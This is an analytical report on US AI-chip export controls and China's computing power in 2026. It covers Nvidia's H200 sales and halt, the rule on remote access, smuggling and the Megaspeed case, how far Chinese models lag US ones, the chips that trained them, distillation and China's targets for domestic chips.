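Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the number of chips in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. At an assumed price of $30,000 each:

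- $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s
- 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion

If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, they would have averaged only $4,000 each. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the difference, because Kessler described exports up to July as minimal. Hong Kong's separate status does not explain it either, because US export rules treat the city as part of China.

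Either the figure of 600,000 chips is too high, or Nvidia or intermediaries still own most of them and they do not appear in Nvidia's reported sales to China. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, so the reported sales are stronger evidence of what Chinese customers had bought. The estimate of 80,000 depends on the assumed price, but even at $20,000 per chip it would rise only to 120,000.

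On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left such sales out of its forecast. Huang had resigned the week before, amid a scandal involving a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. An Nvidia spokesperson told Huamani and Rugaber that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals, so the halt was Nvidia's decision, and the company may be able to resume shipments without a change in US rules.

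### Weaker cards for 2027

Nvidia can also sell Chinese companies chips that fall below the US limits. Its RTX Pro 5500 is a card for powerful desktop computers, but these companies want it for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceed six million. Nvidia expects to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027 and has told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested. A later report put the share at 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

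Since 2023 a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to trigger the controls, so an export-compliant card should be worth at most 0.3 H100s. The orders would then add the following to China's supply:

- if Nvidia fills 10%: 600,000 cards, or up to 180,000 H100-equivalents
- if Nvidia fills 5%: 300,000 cards, or up to 90,000
- if Nvidia fills 1%: 60,000 cards, or up to 18,000

None of this counts towards 2026, because Nvidia planned to send the first samples in December and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. Kwon adds that Chinese companies had avoided an earlier card with similar performance, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was too expensive for what it did. Its price in China has since doubled. The change suggests a severe shortage of computing power, though six million may overstate real demand, since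 buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to order more than they need.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's newest chips and let a Chinese developer train models on them over the internet. The chips never entered China, so figures for Chinese production and imports did not include them.

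Rentals are hard to count because shipment records show where the operator installed the chips, not who uses them. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.9 million foreign H100-equivalents includes rented, purchased and smuggled chips, so it is only an upper limit for each source.

On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to restrict China's remote access to AI chips. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

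The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for anyone who supplies AI chips to a data centre while knowing that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. In chips, that is:

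- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 = about 220 B300s, or roughly three Nvidia racks

Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips, so Chinese companies can no longer rely on rentals for that work unless their suppliers get licences. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among them. On this wording, a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, which could help with inference but would be of little use for a large training run.

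The rule also applies when an operator that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones. It adds licence requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers with American headquarters or parent companies. BIS cited the risk that buyers in those countries would pass chips on.

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. So in early December, Chinese companies could still have been using much of the capacity they had rented before the rule. The effect on China's computing power in 2027 will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

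### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Market prices are the clearest recent evidence that smuggled chips reach China. According to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile, by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Sellers also offered servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, for more than 20 million yuan.

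Offers of Blackwell servers suggest that at least some have reached mainland China. Their high prices suggest that supply is small compared with demand, because competition between sellers would otherwise lower them. But prices alone are not enough to estimate the number of chips. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries, without saying how many.

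Megaspeed buys advanced chips and provides Chinese firms with remote computing power. US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and the department will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that diversion occurred.

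For an estimate of China's computing power, whether analysts count Megaspeed's chips twice matters more than whether the company broke the law. A chip that serves a Chinese customer from a Southeast Asian data centre is rented, but it becomes a smuggled chip if the operator secretly moves it to China. An analyst who uses an operator's purchases to count rented chips, then adds a separate count of smuggled ones, could count the same chip twice.

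### How much licensed sales change the gap

The table adds different numbers of H200s to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, then divides each total by Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's output, 23 million H100-equivalents.

| H200s reaching Chinese companies | Total with Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| 80,000, estimated from Nvidia's sales | 960,000 | 4.2% |
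| 600,000, the reported stock in Hong Kong | 1.48 million | 6.4% |
| 880,000, all that BIS approved by May | 1.76 million | 7.7% |
| 3.4 million, all that Nvidia and AMD requested | 4.28 million | 19% |

Licensed H200 sales therefore seem to have changed the gap very little in 2026, although BIS had approved enough chips to double China's supply from these two sources. The last row is unrealistic for a single year. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD could have shipped 3.4 million chips to China only if US customers had received 6.8 million H200s and MI325Xs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million chips of all types in 2026.

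The table leaves out rented and smuggled chips. As an illustration, if Chinese companies added 500,000 H100-equivalents from those sources in a year, the share in the second row would rise from 4.2% to 6.3%. Uncertainty about rentals and smuggling could therefore matter more than how many H200s Chinese companies bought under licence.

### Whether the United States should sell

Huang argues that Nvidia should sell to China so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American technology. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on a podcast in April 2026 he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country". He says US restrictions have cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing.

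The state of Huawei's CANN software gives this argument some support. Huawei needs leading laboratories to use CANN and expose its faults, but they have less reason to do so if they can buy Nvidia chips.

The argument is weaker on hardware. Selling H200s would slow Huawei if each one replaced an Ascend that Huawei would otherwise have sold. But Huawei already cannot meet demand and has raised its prices, so a customer that buys H200s leaves more Ascends for others. For now, most H200s would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. This could change late in the decade if China solves its HBM shortage and Huawei has to compete for customers.

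The main drawback of selling H200s to China follows from McGuire's view that China trails the United States only in computing power. If he is right, the chips would supply the one input that China cannot yet make in sufficient quantity. McGuire has also criticized Nvidia for selling billions of dollars' worth of chips to Chinese shell companies, according to the title of a November 2026 interview listed by CFR.

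Some critics worry more about military use. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. A week later, a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales. The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

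Beijing limits H200 imports because it does not want Chinese companies to depend on US technology. It also wants them to use Chinese processors for inference wherever possible, so that domestic chipmakers have customers. But it has let in some H200s for training, where Ascend chips have struggled most. If Beijing keeps to this approach, China will get US chips mainly for training, and US sales will neither create the broad dependence that Huang wants nor supply as much computing power as his critics fear.

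Chinese technology companies would probably buy far more US chips if they could. They pay several times the normal price for H200 servers and have ordered millions of weaker cards. Beijing is asking them to accept a shortage now in return for a stronger domestic industry later, and it may relent if the shortage holds back their models.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the existing limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said, noting that the government had curtailed remote access. He saw no need for further restrictions on older Nvidia chips such as the H200.

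His case is stronger for rentals than for direct sales. The remote-access rule is a legal limit on newer chips, which Chinese companies could use abroad in large numbers. By contrast, the small number of H200s in China in early December resulted mostly from Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping. The January rule still allowed BIS to approve more sales, and if Beijing and Nvidia both changed course, hundreds of thousands of H200s could reach China without further change in US policy.

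## Testing what the controls did to Chinese AI models

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without US export controls, so the evidence about their effect is indirect. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because Epoch AI's data on the gap between US and Chinese models start in January 2023, three months after the first national chip controls. The controls also had large loopholes. Chinese companies could import slightly weakened Nvidia chips until late 2023 and rent the strongest ones abroad until November 2026.

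The main hypotheses predict different things:

- If the controls slowed China, Chinese developers should report shortages, pay a premium for US chips, and delay models or limit services. Their lag behind US models should be longer than it would otherwise have been, but it need not grow.
- If the controls made no difference, developers should have roughly the chips they want at normal prices, and new restrictions should not change their plans.
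- If the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance, Chinese chips should have improved faster because of them, and leading laboratories should be moving their training to those chips.

The controls could have slowed Chinese models and helped Chinese chipmakers at the same time. They seem less likely to have made no difference, since sellers in China were asking about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers in October 2026. But Beijing's own import limits caused part of the shortage behind those prices, so US policy doesn't explain the whole increase.

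### The lag in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it measures China's lag as the time since the best US model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

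For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing Chinese and US models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

Four months may be too short. Epoch AI also found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the same gap is worth more time:

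8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 7 months

The two methods give different results because US models improve in jumps. A Chinese model can match the best US model of four months ago and still be 8 points behind the newest one.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

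probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) scores models on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching US models that were two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On mathematics contests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more, so those tests can hardly distinguish them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more reliable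 than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on the private ones.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese developer's model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it performed more like Opus 4.5. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025.

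| Chinese model | Test | Closest US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Arena, front-end coding | ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | none |

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, prompted the strongest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites and apps. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Arena ranks models by having people choose between two models' answers, which measures what people like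 and tests difficult technical work less directly. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3 on cybersecurity, and CAISI reported that it did better than GLM-5.2. But it was far behind the leading US models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes its figure for March 2026, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's top model. A small percentage can still represent months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores only 19% higher than the original GPT-4, although OpenAI released them 29 months apart. A 2.7% lead on that index would be about 4 points, or three and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

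All these tests compare publicly available models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a US developer holds back a model for three months, a measured lag of six months means an actual lag of nine.

In 2026, China's released models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months on overall measures. The gap seems to have narrowed somewhat since 2024, even as the controls tightened. That counts against the claim that the controls steadily pushed China back, but the gap might have been even smaller without them.

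### Which chips trained the leading models

Until recently, the only public evidence came from developers' statements and anonymous reports. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, looks for evidence in the models' weights.

Before training, developers fill a new model with random numbers. Software generates the numbers from a starting number called a seed, and their pattern also depends on the chip, including its number of processor cores. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for patterns that matched the published weights.

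| Model | Developer | Released | Matching Nvidia chip | Estimated chips for the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | Hopper | 2,048 (disclosed) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Blackwell | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | Blackwell | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Blackwell | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | Blackwell | 1,100–1,650 |

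The matches are very unlikely to be accidental. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each Blackwell model was between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

However, the fingerprint identifies only the chip that created the starting weights. A developer could create them on one chip and train on another, though it would have little reason to. The weights also do not show where the chips were. Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in Malaysia at the time, so a match does not prove smuggling.

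The newest models that Unemployment Labs could analyze from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation of chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", or large systems of specialized AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia chips in the model's weights. So at least one large Chinese model may have been trained without Nvidia chips, but the best-known ones were not.

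If GLM-5.2 was among the models trained on Hopper chips, Z.ai got within six months of the US frontier on older chips, while DeepSeek was eight months behind on newer Blackwells. This is only weak evidence that the choice of chip matters less than how well a developer uses it, because the two companies differ in many other ways.

The US lead looks very different when measured by models than by chips, partly because a country with a small share of the world's AI chips can still have plenty for one training run. A run on 3,000 Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, uses the equivalent of about 7,500 H100s. That is less than 0.3% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use.

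A shortage of Ascends also seems unlikely to be why Moonshot used Nvidia chips. If a 910C performed as well in pre-training as the Shenzhen team measured in post-training, about 9,000 910Cs would match 3,000 Blackwells running at 35% of their 16-bit peak. If the Blackwells ran in FP8, it would take about 18,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Software and reliability problems are more likely reasons, and they reportedly caused DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend to fail.

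### What a tenfold shortage should cost

If one developer has a tenth of another's computing power, it can wait until better methods make the same model ten times cheaper to train. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings:

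3.3 × 8 = about 27 months

Epoch AI's data show a similar result. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a tenth of the training computation. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell tenfold in at most 25 months.

But the smaller developer can also buy more chips while it waits. Suppose its computing power grows 2.5 times a year, as the world's supply of new AI chips has done. Better methods add a factor of 2.8 a year, since 12 months contain one and a half halvings:

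- combined growth: 2.8 × 2.5 = about 7 times a year
- time to grow tenfold: 12 × log(10) ÷ log(7) = about 14 months

With the full range of five to 14 months per halving, the result runs from 11 to 18 months.

The calculation assumes that both developers know the same methods, that the methods work equally well at both scales, and that the smaller developer's chips keep arriving at the global rate. It also uses a rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured for pre-training up to 2023. Reasoning models improve partly through training after pre-training, where the compute needed may have fallen faster.

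Even so, 14 months is much longer than the measured lag, and the real difference in training compute may be more than tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 16 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 120 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, scored only 2.4 points lower on the ECI, which is equivalent to two months of progress at the recent pace.

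Extra computing power seems to improve models only modestly and unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much computation as GPT-5, though it labels its figures for both US models speculative. Grok 4 still scored lower. Chinese developers have also put unusual effort into saving computation, using mixtures of experts, sparse attention and training in 8-bit numbers. These methods get more out of each operation, but US developers can adopt them too once they are public.

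### Learning from US models

Chinese developers can also save computation through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments that made those answers good.

Distillation may shorten China's lag by several months. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at about three to six months and thought it could widen to nine if they completely lost access to US models' outputs. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) relays the estimate from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Taken literally, it implies that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, which is much of the difference between the measured lag and the 14 months in the example. These were informal estimates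 from an internal discussion, but the researchers had good reason to know how much DeepSeek depended on US models' outputs.

The evidence on individual models is weaker. US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence of this and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in attacking software. That is plausible if US models refuse to answer questions about attacking software, because distillation would then provide no answers to learn from. But GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in cybersecurity than overall, so the pattern does not hold for every Chinese model.

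Reuters reported that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the two companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could reveal whether another model was trained on it.

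Published research also shortens the lag, because a developer that reads about a method doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments behind it. The exchange goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### Where the shortage shows

A chip shortage may affect how many users a company can serve more than it affects the company's benchmark scores, because running a benchmark takes very little computing power. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, has 489 problems and allows up to 500,000 tokens for each, or at most 245 million tokens in total. Huawei measured how fast DeepSeek-R1 runs on a large system of Ascend 910C chips, and at the rate it found per chip, generating that many tokens would take the equivalent of one chip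 running for about 35 hours.

Serving a popular product takes far more chips. At the same rate, serving ten million people, each with a coding agent producing a million tokens a day, would take about 60,000 910Cs running at full speed around the clock. A developer with too few chips has to limit its customers, raise prices or serve a smaller model, none of which would lower its best model's test score.

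Chinese models' popularity abroad does not rule out such a shortage. Parekh points out that these models led token use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. But anyone can run an open-weight model, so companies outside China can serve it on their own Nvidia chips. CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H200s and B200s.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Before a final training run, they train many smaller models to find out which ideas work. With fewer chips, they can test fewer ideas and may rely more on methods others have already proved. This could keep China a close follower and make it harder for China to take the lead.

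Chinese developers have described both problems. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation, and that it planned to fix this with more pre-training. The admission is credible because it explains a weakness in DeepSeek's own product, though it does not mention export controls.

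### What Chinese companies spend

The effects of export controls are easy to confuse with the effects of smaller budgets. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent about $24 billion in the same quarter of 2025. So even without controls, Alibaba would probably have bought fewer chips than its largest American rivals.

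But Alibaba's budget does not seem to be its main constraint. It has a strong cash buffer, and its revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53% in a year. A consultant told Chan that Chinese businesses still had much "untapped demand" for these services. Alibaba would therefore probably buy more of the best chips if it could.

Companies have also spent heavily abroad. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. These chips have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. An estimate that compares only spending within China would miss such projects.

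### Did the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a large group of customers with few alternatives, which it could not easily have won by itself. Before the controls, a Chinese laboratory had little reason to struggle with Ascend software, but by 2026 DeepSeek was ordering Ascends in large numbers. Huawei's suppliers benefited too, since the loss of South Korean HBM left Chinese chip designers dependent on CXMT.

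Other Chinese companies are designing their own chips. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that chip designers are responding to the latest restrictions by working with domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves.

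Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released CANN in 2018 and the original Ascend 910 in 2019, before the United States restricted AI chip exports to all of China in 2022. The controls therefore did not create the policy, but they may have made companies follow it sooner, as the change in Huawei's customers suggests.

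The controls on manufacturing had the opposite effect. They are probably why the 950 has less computing power than the 910C, which relied heavily on TSMC's dies. Without the 2020 rule, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC and used each new process as it became available. It would have faced more competition from Nvidia in China, but its own chips would have been much better.

So far the loss of manufacturing seems to outweigh the gain in customers. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand does little to increase its output in the short run. If the controls had made China self-reliant in AI chips, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had less reason to train their 2026 models on Nvidia chips. The critics' argument could look stronger in the 2030s if the money and experience from today's captive market help Chinese companies solve their memory and lithography problems.

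### After the November restrictions

Chinese companies reacted quickly to the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. Alibaba said the rule might affect some of its plans for data centres outside China, and that it was still assessing the consequences. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Tencent said its next AI model would be late and that development would slow.

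Both companies are publicly listed and have to be careful about what they tell investors, so their warnings are more credible than anonymous complaints. But data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get licences, so delays announced in November probably also stem from earlier shortages and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s. Constantin reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also running late, and the same caution applies to that delay.

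Moonshot appears to be especially exposed. It got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, which were vital to training Kimi K3, according to The Information's account as relayed by Parekh. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training.

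Chinese developers will have lost most unlicensed access to large foreign clusters by February 2027, so the models they start training after that will test chip controls better than any so far. If these models still lag US models by four to eight months, computing power probably matters less than supporters of the controls believe. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because US companies began to block distillation only two months before the government restricted rentals.

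## Judging China's targets for domestic chips

Chinese officials and companies have set many targets for domestic chips, most of them as percentages of the Chinese market. China can meet these percentage targets by buying fewer foreign chips, even if its own chips get no better and its factories make no more of them. Progress towards them therefore doesn't necessarily show that China is catching up, though news reports often treat it as a sign that it is.

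### The targets and who set them

| Target | Who set it | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, then 70%, of core components and key materials from domestic sources | State Council, Made in China 2025 | 2020 and 2025 | published plan |
| More than 50% domestic chips in AI computing centres | Shanghai | 2025 | published plan |
| Ability to build AI computing centres entirely from domestic technology | Beijing city | 2027 | published plan |
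| Only domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres | central government | from 2025 | press reports |
| At least 50% domestic equipment in new chip factory capacity | central government | from 2025 | press reports |
| 80% domestic silicon in a national grid of AI data centres | central government | draft, 2026 | press reports |
| About 1.5 million Ascend chips | Huawei | 2026 | press reports |

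In its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, the State Council set a 70% self-sufficiency goal for core basic components and key basic materials, a much wider category than chips, though the figure is often quoted as a chip target. If it is read that way, China missed the first stage badly. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 15.9% of the chips sold there in 2020, by value. Companies with headquarters in China made only 5.9%, because foreign firms such as Samsung and SK Hynix owned many of the factories.

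The city of Beijing's 2024 plan calls for the ability to build a data centre that uses only Chinese chips, which one successful project could demonstrate. News coverage also simplified this target, often reporting that all chips in the city's data centres would be Chinese by 2027.

The strictest national rules are unpublished. In November 2025, Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. In December, Reuters reported the 50% rule for factory equipment. Officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not always available, so it probably has the least effect on factories that make AI chips.

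Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) lists headlines about two other measures: the $295 billion draft plan for the national data-centre grid and the addition of Chinese AI chips to an official procurement list of "secure and reliable" products. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips but set no percentage target.

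Huawei's public commitments are mostly launch dates, such as those for four chips by 2028 in Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). Its production goals come from anonymous sources and are easy to misread. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The later figure of 1.5 million chips would require 3 million dies, because the 910C and both versions of the 950 have two compute dies each. Either Huawei raised its goal sharply or the reports counted different things.

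Huawei also expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. Even the cheap 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan ($9,000) early in the year, so $12 billion looks too low for that many chips unless large customers get big discounts.

### One set of shipments, four shares

Suppose Chinese companies buy 600,000 of Huawei's 950PRs and 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s in a year, and each H200 costs $30,000. The 950PR has about half the computing power of an H100 and now costs about 80,000 yuan, or $12,000. The H200 has the same computing power as an H100.

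| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 300,000 | 400,000 | 43% |
| Value | $7.2 billion | $12 billion | 38% |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 0.84 | 1.92 | 30% |

An official who wanted to show that China had met a 50% target would count units, while a critic would use almost any other measure. If the Nvidia chips were H20s instead of H100s, the domestic share of computing power would rise to 83%, because an H20 has 15% of the computing power of an H100. The domestic share of units would stay at 60%.

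The definition of "domestic" matters as much. Market researchers usually classify a chip by the company that sells it, so a 910C counts as Chinese even if it contains compute dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. By that definition, Huawei's switch to dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT does not raise China's share, although it is a large step towards self-sufficiency.

Figures for shipments to China cover only new chips and leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as the 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese designs supply about a third of all the AI computing power Chinese companies can use, even though they made up well over a third of the chips shipped in 2025.

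### What IDC counted in early 2026

The most detailed count for 2026 comes from the market research firm IDC and covers January to June. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites it through Reuters. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment newsletter, gives a total of 2.008 million chips, which is consistent with the published shares. The table uses that total to estimate the figures marked "about".

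| Supplier | Share of shipments | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

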